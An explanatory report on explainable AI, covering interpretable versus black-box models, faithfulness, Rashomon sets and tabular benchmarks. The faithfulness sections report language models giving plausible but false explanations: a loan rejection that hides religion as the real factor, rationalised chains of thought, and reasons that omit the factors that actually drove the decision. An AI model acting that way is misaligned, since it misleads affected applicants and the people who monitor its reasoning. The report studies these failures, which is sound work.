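# Explainable AI and the trade-off between interpretability and performance

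## What does it mean for an AI system to explain its outputs?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to let people find out why an AI system produced a particular output. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most AI systems now in use learn their rules from data instead, usually in a form that people can't read. Researchers have responded by building systems that people can read, by computing explanations after the output is produced, and by having systems give their reasons in words. Any of these approaches may reduce accuracy, require more computing power, or produce false explanations.

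Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the bank rejects her because a model's output for her application falls below the bank's cut-off. If she asks why, the explanation the bank can give depends on the kind of model it uses.

### Models and their scores

A model is a formula that turns inputs into an output and contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the outputs fit past cases with known outcomes, here old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With ten inputs, it has eleven parameters to inspect. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models using logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason, according to a company report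 cited in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016).

A neural network is made of layers of units that all perform a similar step. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer, so any one input affects the output along many paths. A language model is a large neural network, often with billions of parameters, whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. It can answer questions about loans without being trained on loan records. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) wrote out loan applications as text, one feature per line, and asked four small language models for the probability of repayment.

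A neural network is a black box, which means that a person cannot follow its path from input to output, even with all its parameters printed out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand it if the company published it.

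The simplest measure of how well a model predicts is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is. In the data used by AlMarri and colleagues, borrowers repaid 63,629 of 79,206 loans in full, so a rule that approves every loan is right 80.3% of the time without helping the bank tell which loans will be repaid. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen repaid loan higher than a randomly chosen unpaid one, with ties counting half. Guessing and approving every loan both give an AUC of 0.5, while a perfect ranking gives 1. The four language models scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on these loans, which is better than chance but not by much.

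Loss depends on how confident the model was. The usual form, called logistic loss or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over all cases. If the model gave repayment a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the borrower repays and 2.30 when she does not. Training works by lowering the loss. For language models, researchers compute the same quantity on the next piece of text.

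All of these scores require only the model's outputs and the true outcomes. Lipton infers from this that when people also ask for an explanation, they probably care about something the scores leave out. For example, a lending model could have an excellent AUC and still depend on a fact about the applicant that the bank should not use.

### What each route would tell the applicant

The bank could use an interpretable model, one built so that a person can see how it reaches an output. For example, a scorecard might give two points for accounts more than five years old on average, two points for debt payments below 40% of income, and one point for a year without a late payment. The bank lends at four points or more. The applicant has old accounts and has paid on time, but her debt payments take 48% of her income, so she has three points. Because the scorecard is the whole calculation, she can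 check the sum without a separate explanation and see that getting her debt payments below 40% would bring her to five.

This works because the card is short. Lipton objects to calling whole families of models interpretable, because a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, the part of many language-processing networks that weights the words of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected how the networks reached their outputs.

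If the bank prefers to keep a neural network, it can run a separate method on the trained model to produce a post-hoc explanation. This may be a feature attribution, which gives a number for each input, such as how much her debts lowered the predicted probability and how much her long credit history raised it. One way to get these numbers is to fit a small linear model to the network's behaviour on applications similar to hers. The bank may instead offer her a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, the applicant learns that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The network predicts as well as before, but the explanation is separate from it and can be wrong about how it works. Rudin argues that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model in every case could replace it.

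With a language model, the bank can ask for a decision and the reasons for it together. The reasons the model gives are called a self-explanation. They may come after the answer or in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Either way, the applicant gets an explanation in ordinary English, written at whatever level she likes. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) explain that self-explanations deserve caution because a language model generates them by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it reached that prediction.

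AlMarri and colleagues asked four models whether each of 12 numerical features of a loan would count for repayment, against it, or neither way. They then compared the replies with a feature attribution computed from the models' actual predictions. Agreement ranged from 25% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompt; random guessing would give about 33%. This is only modest evidence about the explanation a given applicant would receive, because the questions concerned features in general rather than a particular refusal, and the attributions are themselves estimates.

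### A note on words

Writers disagree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lipton found in 2016 that "interpretability" had no settled meaning, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still distinguish the two terms while others use them interchangeably. Jacovi and Goldberg treat them as synonyms. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 practitioners took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and explainability emerged as the broader term. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead defines explainable AI as the narrower term, covering only secondary models that approximate the original and measures of how much each variable matters.

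From here on, this report uses the two terms much as practitioners do. "Interpretable" describes a model that a person can read, and "explainable" describes any system that comes with an explanation, however it was produced.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debts. She may find this explanation convincing whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a printout of every calculation in a neural network would be faithful but not convincing to people.

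People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it seems sensible. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The check has to involve the model's behaviour. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes finding which factors in the input most affect the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions the same ones.

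An explanation can predict most of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that forecasts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Because race correlates with both in the American data she works with, somebody could build a fairly accurate imitation that predicts arrest from race. That imitation would be wrong as an explanation, because the original model never used race.

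An AI system's explanation of its output can be plausible but false. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They made two versions of an application, identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the company Anthropic, approved one version and rejected the other. The rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Either one would satisfy most readers on its own, but the ratio was the same in both versions, so it cannot account for the different decisions.

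A difference within a single pair could be an accident, because language models do not always give the same answer twice. But across all 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. The effect is small, and the applications did not come from a bank. Rewriting the applications to create the pairs may also have changed more than religion in some cases, though Arcuschin and colleagues filtered for this.

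A reason of this sort is a post-hoc rationalisation, a plausible reason given for an output that came about in another way. The name resembles "post-hoc explanation", which means an explanation that a separate method computes after training. Such an explanation may well be faithful, whereas a rationalisation is unfaithful by definition, whoever or whatever produces it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) applies the idea to chains of thought, where it means steps constructed backwards to justify an answer that was already fixed.

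Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example they print it reasons correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. They suspect that the model leans towards one answer before it starts reasoning, although they allow that a change of wording might also make a model recall different facts.

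People also give explanations that differ from their real reasons. Lipton mentions universities that attributed admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender. He warns that rewarding machines for explanations people like could train them to do the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning may be the worst kind when somebody relies on it, as a judge might when reading a forecast of reoffending. But they also regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable and want researchers to measure it by degree. On that view, an explanation can leave things out and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models were better at predicting what a language model would do after seeing its self-explanations, a property known as simulatability. The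 improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This doesn't show that self-explanations fully describe the model's reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that they are uninformative.

### Who wants explanations

Much of the demand for explanations comes from developers who want to find errors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which explanations were often used only for internal troubleshooting and never reached users. Rudin describes one such error, in which a neural network for X-ray images had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of equipment and not anything about the patient's body. An explanation used to find errors has to be faithful to the model, but a layperson hardly needs to be able to follow it.

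A bank loan officer has to decide whether to accept a particular output, so an overall accuracy figure is of limited use to her. Lipton says it also matters which cases a model gets right. A plausible explanation can do harm in this situation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's self-explanations persuasive even though its prediction was wrong.

Regulators, auditors and people who monitor language models in use want to know whether a system uses factors it should not. Reading the model's stated reasons is an easy way to check, but in tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, each of the seven models responded to at least one factor that its chain of thought did not cite.

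The applicant wants to contest the decision or get a different one next time, and in some places the law gives her a right to reasons. Lipton concludes that an explanation is useful for this only if it makes definite claims that she can show to be false, and if the decision can then change. Even a true reason may not be enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States, where applicants are ineligible if they have assets above $100,000 or own a suitable home. The family fails on both counts. A language model, given the rules and the application, attributes the refusal to the assets alone, which is correct but incomplete. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will still be refused because of the home.

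## Why would explainability cost performance at all?

A bank that uses a readable scorecard to decide on loans does not need a separate explanation that might be false. Many researchers expect the scorecard to predict less accurately, because they believe that the most accurate models are too complicated to read. A simple mathematical argument supports them, but it applies to the best model that could exist, whereas the bank has to find its model using a limited number of old loans.

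### Where the belief comes from

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) is a famous statement of the belief that explainability reduces performance. It divides statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume that a formula of a certain kind, often a linear one, generated the data, and they estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat the source of the data as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and wanted more of them to join the second.

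He supported his case partly by comparing single decision trees with forests. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a case, with an output at the end of each branch. A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees, and its output is the one most of them give. To make the trees differ, the training procedure considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each question.

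People can easily follow a single decision tree. When Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, one of them noticed the slow district without prompting. Following the votes of 100 trees in a random forest is much harder. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

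In Breiman's tests, the forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets, though the gap varied widely. On a data set of letters, the tree got 12.4% of cases wrong and the forest 3.4%. On one about diabetes, the error rates were 25.3% and 24.2%. Breiman concluded that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better, and advised people to aim for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

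The same belief appears in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the US military research agency's call for proposals for a new programme. It describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability: deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is often the most accurate and the least explainable, and decision trees are the reverse. The next day, in slides with the same title, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), plotted prediction accuracy against explainability for some fifteen techniques. He marked explainability as "notional".

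DARPA did not consider the trade-off between explainability and performance inevitable. Its programme aimed to find techniques that were easier to explain and still performed well, and the call for proposals provided for an evaluator to measure both qualities against existing methods.

### Rudin's objections

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She reprints the DARPA plot and points out that it isn't based on data. Its axes have no units, and it isn't clear which algorithms would produce such a curve. She asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018. Removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse will always create a trade-off, but an analyst wouldn't build a simple model for a real problem that way.

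Rudin's complaint about CART also applies to Breiman's experiment, because his single trees came from CART. Such methods choose one question at a time and never reconsider the tree as a whole. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would have been equally accurate. So Breiman showed that forests beat the trees people could grow in 2001, but better small trees may have existed.

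Rudin also objects that the plot treats the data as fixed. In practice, analysts look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data and try again, which is easier if they can read the model. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Correcting and reprocessing the data made a larger difference. The most accurate models her team found were sparse, meaning they used few inputs.

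If interpretability helps people improve the data, it may raise accuracy overall. But this is one project, and Rudin does not say how large the improvement was. Her experience also does not show how common such cases are. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but she mostly discusses problems where the inputs are meaningful facts about a person or a piece of equipment. For images, she accepts that deep learning brought major gains.

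Rudin also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the gap. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which gives researchers a reason to leave out strong simple models or tune them carelessly. This is plausible, but she does not measure the effect.

### The best possible model and the one training finds

Let F be the set of all models that the bank could consider, and G the interpretable ones among them. L(f) is the true error of a model f, the share of cases it would get wrong if the bank could test it on an unlimited number of new applicants. Since every model in G is also in F, the lowest true error in G cannot be below the lowest in F:

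min L(g) over G ≥ min L(f) over F

For any data, requiring a model to be interpretable can raise the best achievable error or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The error is unchanged when one of the best models in F is interpretable.

However, the bank cannot observe L. It has only its records of past loans, and training selects a model that fits those records well. Some models fit them by luck, and the more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the winner was merely lucky. This is overfitting. The true error of the chosen model is therefore the lowest error in its class plus an excess, which comes from having picked the wrong member of the class. The difference between choosing from G and choosing from F is:

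(lowest error in G − lowest error in F) − (excess in F − excess in G)

The first bracket is never negative. The second is often positive, especially when there are few past cases, because it is easier to pick well from a smaller class. If the second bracket is larger than the first, the interpretable model predicts better.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses a standard bound on overfitting for a finite class of models. If the class has N models and there are n past cases, with probability at least 1 − δ no model's true error exceeds its error on the past cases by more than √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/2n). With 1,000 loans and a probability of 95%, this limit is 7.8 percentage points for a class of 5,000 models and 24.4 points for a class of 10^50. With 100,000 loans, it is 0.8 and 2.4 points. More data thus removes most of the small class's advantage, while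 the large class still contains any better models it had.

These are worst-case limits, and real models usually overfit much less. Analysts can also restrain complex models. A forest, for example, averages many trees, which cancels out some of the random error in each. One of Breiman's data sets, on types of glass, had only 214 cases, yet the forest's error was 22.0%, against 30.4% for the single tree. So the simpler model isn't always more accurate when data is scarce, and people have to measure whether interpretability reduces accuracy on a given problem.

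### When many models are good enough

The bank may not need the very best model. Suppose it would accept any model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible. If f* is the best model in F, the acceptable models are

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less. The name goes back to Breiman, who took it from a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. With 30 inputs, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of these models may fit within 1% of the best one. When he trained a small neural network 100 times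 from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

Breiman thought this was a problem for anyone using a model to learn which inputs matter, since equally good models gave different answers. He also thought that averaging the competing models could produce a more accurate and stable one. Rudin instead concludes that if many models are equally good, an expert can choose the one that is easiest to read without losing accuracy.

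Semenova, Rudin and Parr try to work out when such a model exists. Their argument is that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, because there are many chances for one to fall inside it. Suppose that 0.1% of all the models in F are good enough, and that G contains 5,000 simple models spread through F like random draws. Each draw misses the Rashomon set with probability 0.999. The chance that at least one lands inside is

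1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

They also prove a more careful version that accounts for limited data. With 100,000 models in F, of which 0.1% are good enough, 5,156 randomly drawn simple models suffice for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If 5% of the models are good enough, 104 suffice.

The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If only 0.01% of models are good enough, the chance that at least one of 5,000 simple models is good enough falls to about 39%. The result depends even more on the assumption of random draws, which Semenova and colleagues themselves call artificial. Simple models aren't picked at random, and many scorecards are near copies of one another, so if one is poor, the others probably are too. If the 5,000 models were 50 groups of near-identical ones, they would count as only 50 independent draws, and the chance would be about 5% even if 0.1% of models were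 good enough.

Simple models may also all fail for the same reason. For example, an outcome might occur only when exactly one of two switches is on. A scorecard gives each switch some points and compares the total with a cut-off. The totals for "both on" and "both off" add up to the same number as the totals for the two mixed cases, so no cut-off can have both mixed cases above it and the other two below. If the four combinations are equally common, every such scorecard gets at least a quarter of cases wrong, and having 5,000 of them doesn't help. A decision tree with two levels of questions gets every case right and is just as easy to read. Whether simplicity reduces accuracy can therefore depend on which models count as simple.

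Semenova and colleagues also give conditions that do not involve random draws. One is that every complex model has a simple one close to it, as every point on a map is close to some point on a fine grid. The other is that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. Under these conditions, if the Rashomon set includes every model within a large enough distance of one of its members, it must include a simple model. These conditions are more realistic for scorecards with whole-number points, which form a grid among linear models. The first condition fails in the example of the switches, because no scorecard is close to the correct rule.

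The bank cannot check directly whether its Rashomon set is large, because the definition uses the true error. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several different standard methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. They also examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, the training error fell as the models became more complex and then levelled off. Beyond that point, extra complexity mostly added worse models.

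This is evidence that people often use bigger trees or polynomials than they need. It is weaker evidence that they can give up black boxes without losing performance, because it only compares models of one type. A small tree can perform as well as the best single tree and still perform worse than a forest. To conclude that no performance is lost, one has to include forests and neural networks in F.

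Finding the best small tree or scorecard is also computationally hard, and the methods available in 2001 relied on shortcuts. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, revisits Breiman's essay after 25 years of advances in computing power and argues that his trade-off does not hold in general. She attributes part of the apparent accuracy gap between interpretable models and others to poor search methods.

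### Why noise helps simple models

Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that a loan application can't record. This randomness in outcomes is called noise, and it makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart.

Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, which is less than one half. A model that would otherwise have had error L is now wrong in two situations: when it was wrong before and the outcome stays the same, and when it was right before and the outcome flips. Its new error is

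L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

If ρ is 0.25, a model with an error of 10% rises to 30%, and one with an error of 12% rises to 31%. The gap between the two models shrinks from two percentage points to one. A bank that accepts any model within one percentage point of the best would have rejected the second model before but would accept it now, so the Rashomon set has grown.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise can also lead analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's error on past cases a less reliable guide to its true error. Complex models then do noticeably worse on cases held back from training, so a sensible analyst switches to simpler ones. Semenova and colleagues simulated such an analyst with decision trees on four real data sets. The best tree depth decreased as they flipped more of the outcomes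 at random.

They also counted the good trees directly. In 12 data sets, including one on credit from FICO, they added noise by flipping up to 25% of the outcomes, then listed every sparse tree of depth four that performed nearly as well as the best one. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight theoretical bounds.

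From this they reject the premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate for decisions such as loans and bail. Their experiments show that noise increases the number of good trees and makes deep trees less useful, but they don't establish this conclusion because they don't compare an interpretable model with the best black box on each problem. Breiman's results only partly fit the idea. His forest gained little on the diabetes data, where errors were common, and a lot on the letters data, where they were rare. But it also gained eight points on the glass data, where errors were common.

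### Pixels and raw text

All of this assumes that G contains some reasonable models, which is likely when the inputs are facts such as income and late payments, but much less likely when they are pixels. Breiman's data on handwritten postcode digits described each image by the brightness of 256 pixels. A single tree got 17.1% of the digits wrong, a forest 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. The lowest error he mentions for these data, 4.1%, came from a method that used products of up to four pixel values as extra inputs.

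The tree was not a useful explanation either. It is easy to understand a question about whether the 93rd pixel is dark, but the answer gives almost no information about which digit it is, and it can change if the digit moves slightly to one side. Rudin notes that using fewer inputs does not make a model of pixels easier to understand. Digit images also have less of the noise that helps simple models, since people usually agree on which digit they see. If a model confuses sevens with ones, those errors are not due to chance, and they put it outside the Rashomon set.

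Raw text has a similar problem. A single letter means nothing by itself, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it. An applicant who writes that she has "never missed a payment" uses most of the same words as one who has missed several. A model that gives each word a fixed number of points can easily mistake one for the other.

Rudin's answer is to define interpretability differently for each kind of data. For photographs of birds, she describes neural networks that compare parts of the picture with typical parts of known species, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Another option is to turn the raw data into meaningful inputs first, as her team did over repeated rounds of work with New York data that included free-text repair tickets. A bank could likewise pay someone to read applicants' letters and record whether they mention a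 lost job. The model could then stay simple, but the reading would take human labour, and anything the reader did not think to record would be left out of the model.

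## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, such as loan records with one row per borrower and one column per fact. Interpretable models have the best chance of matching black boxes on this kind of data because the columns usually mean something to a person. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that many practitioners still hesitate to give up the accuracy of a black box and prefer to explain it afterwards. Whether that is sensible depends on how accurate interpretable models are, and they have improved a great deal since Breiman compared single trees with forests.

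### One curve per feature

Logistic regression gives each input one fixed weight, so the step from no late payments to one counts exactly as much as the step from five to six. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, which can rise, flatten or fall as the data require. For an applicant with features x₁ to xₚ, the score is

s = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

β is a constant, the intercept, and each f is the curve for one feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model turns the score s into a probability with the logistic regression formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

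Suppose the bank uses a GAM to predict the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The intercept is −1.5. The applicant uses most of her credit-card limit, and the curve for card use has a height of +1.2 at that point. Her missed payments add 0.9, and her income takes off 0.2. The total is

−1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.4

which corresponds to a probability of about 60%.

These numbers look like a feature attribution, but no separate method is needed to estimate them, because the model adds them up to compute its output. The applicant can see that card use counted most against her, and she can work out that if her payment record had contributed nothing, the total would have been −0.5 and the probability 38%. Every applicant with the same card use gets the same +1.2, so the bank can print the curves and check the whole model before using it.

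The contributions add up in the score but not in the probability, because the effect of a change in score on risk depends on the starting score. Taking 0.9 off this applicant's score lowers her risk by 22 percentage points. For somebody with a score of −2, the same change lowers it by only 7 points, from 12% to 5%.

### How an Explainable Boosting Machine draws the curves

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) call the training method cyclic gradient boosting in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. "Boosting" means that each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by earlier trees, and "cyclic" means that training rotates through the features.

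Suppose training starts by giving every past borrower a score of −1.5, which means an 18% probability of failing to repay. That prediction is too low by 0.82 for a borrower who failed to repay and too high by 0.18 for one who repaid. The procedure fits a small tree to these errors, with card use as the only input. If 30% of the borrowers who used more than 80% of their limit failed to repay, the predictions for that group were too low by 0.12 on average. The procedure then raises the part of the curve for card use above 80% by a small fraction of that amount, and adjusts the rest of the curve in the same way.

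Next it recalculates the errors and fits a small tree that uses only missed payments, then does the same for each remaining feature. It then returns to card use and starts another round. There may be thousands of rounds. At the end, the trees for card use add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the bank can store as a lookup table.

People who use most of their credit limit also tend to miss payments. If the procedure fitted the card-use curve completely before starting on missed payments, the card-use curve would include the effect of both. Alternating between features in small steps divides the effect between related features.

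LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used black boxes, also add up boosted trees. Each of their trees can split on several features, so one tree might single out young applicants with high card use and a recent move. Nobody can group such trees by individual feature, and the sum of hundreds of them is too complicated to follow.

An EBM restricted to single features loses some accuracy when features matter in combination. Like a scorecard, a sum of separate curves cannot get the two-switch example right. The usual remedy is to add a few terms that each depend on two features, which people can view as a coloured grid. The standard EBM software picks the pairs with a quick greedy search called FAST. Jia and colleagues note that such terms can improve predictions but often make the model harder to interpret, which is a reason to add only a few.

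### Small trees and point scores

Two other kinds of interpretable model give up more flexibility to become shorter: point scores, like the bank's scorecard, and sparse decision trees.

Unlike CART, GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) looks for the best tree overall, judged by its error plus a penalty for each leaf (the end of a branch). If the penalty is one percentage point of error, for example, an extra leaf must reduce error by more than that to be worth adding. The program cannot try every tree, so it calculates the lowest penalised error that any tree in a group could reach and discards the group if that is no better than the best tree found so far. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the result as provably optimal, though only for inputs that take two values. A feature such as income must first be converted into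 a set of yes-or-no questions.

### Pneumonia and home loans

The best-known argument for GAMs comes from a 2015 hospital study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They trained a GAM with some pairwise terms to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried. They found from its terms that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

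The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma as emergencies, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Because asthma had its own term, doctors could find and remove the problem without changing the rest of the model. A black box trained on the same records could easily have learned the same rule without anybody noticing.

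This case also shows a weakness in using accuracy to judge models. On records from the same hospitals, a model with the asthma rule scores better than one without it, because patients with asthma did die less often there. The doctors' correction would therefore count as a loss in a comparison of test scores. Somebody with medical knowledge still had to look at the model's curves to recognize that the rule was dangerous and object to it.

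In the second case, FICO released data on applications for home-equity credit in 2018 and invited researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which combined several small scores, each based on related facts about the applicant, into one overall estimate of risk. According to Rudin's slides, the model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 73% for the best black box.

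The gap of 0.8 percentage points is too small to show that the readable model was better, because even with 10,000 test applicants, chance could move either figure by about 0.9 points. The result does suggest that a black box offered little or no advantage on these data. However, loan outcomes are noisy, which makes these data a favourable case for readable models.

### Comparisons on many data sets

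Single cases can be unrepresentative, especially when the people reporting them built one of the models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 training runs in all. They also judged how easy the GAMs' plots were to interpret. They concluded that there is no *strict* trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

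That conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, in which a more readable model always predicts worse. A few data sets where a GAM matches the black boxes are enough to refute that. A bank might still lose accuracy on average by choosing a GAM. Having seven GAMs to choose from also favors the interpretable models, because one of them may do well where the others fail.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* takes a similar view to Kruschel and colleagues and calls it almost magical that simple but accurate models exist for so many real data sets.

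Billa and colleagues used far more data, with 137 data sets for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for binary classification (choosing between two classes). They trained models more than 700,000 times. However, they compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results show which one to choose but not how much accuracy it loses compared with a black box.

For regression, the methods ranked in a fairly stable order, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. Properties of a data set, such as how close to linear it is, could be used to predict which method would do well. For classification, there was no stable order, and the same properties were of little use. Loan decisions are a classification problem, so a bank would have to try several interpretable models on its own records.

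They also found that methods explicitly designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train, and they call this an "interpretability tax". This is to be expected, since good small models are hard to find. The extra training time is probably acceptable for a bank, because it trains the model only occasionally and applying a tree with five questions takes almost no time.

Measuring how accuracy falls as interpretability rises requires placing trees, curves and formulas on one scale of interpretability. Billa and colleagues decline to do this because they see no consistent, objective way to compare such different models. Any correlation between accuracy and interpretability depends on how researchers score each model's readability. Comparing one good readable model with the best black boxes avoids this problem.

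### TabArena

The most useful source for this comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) started with 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51, dropping duplicates, artificial data, data that were really images, and data sets with fewer than 500 training cases, among others. They tested each adjustable model with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives. They also tested "ensembles", which average several versions of the same model.

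This design partly addresses Rudin's suspicion that researchers tune simple models carelessly, because the EBM's developers chose its range of settings. Another of her objections still applies, because Erickson and colleagues left the inputs unchanged. They acknowledge that reworking the features could raise accuracy and change the ranking. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure any benefit from a readable model helping people find and fix errors in the data.

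TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every data set is treated as a match between each pair of models, and the one with the lower error wins. If a model's rating is D points higher than its opponent's, its expected share of wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The ratings are set so that a random forest with default settings scores 1,000.

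Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the ratings of 99 entries from October 2026. They work for Bairong, a company in Beijing, and published the table to show where their own model ranked, which was 11th. They have an interest in that result but no obvious reason to misreport the EBM's rating. TabArena's official leaderboard is online and changes as people submit new models.

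The table below gives some of these ratings. "Tuned" means that the best settings were used, and the win rates follow from the formula.

| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1,410 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned ensemble | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned ensemble | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
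| Linear model, tuned ensemble | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction, but the EBM, a type of GAM, now beats them on most data sets. It also does much better than linear models, so replacing fixed weights with curves recovers a good deal of accuracy. However, LightGBM would be expected to beat the EBM on about 36 of the 51 data sets, and the difference between their ratings is larger than the margins of error Cheng and colleagues give.

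This is consistent with Kruschel and colleagues, because the EBM should still win on about 15 data sets, enough to rule out a strict trade-off. But apart from the random forest, the models in the table are ordered roughly as DARPA sketched, with the least readable at the top.

### Tuning makes a difference

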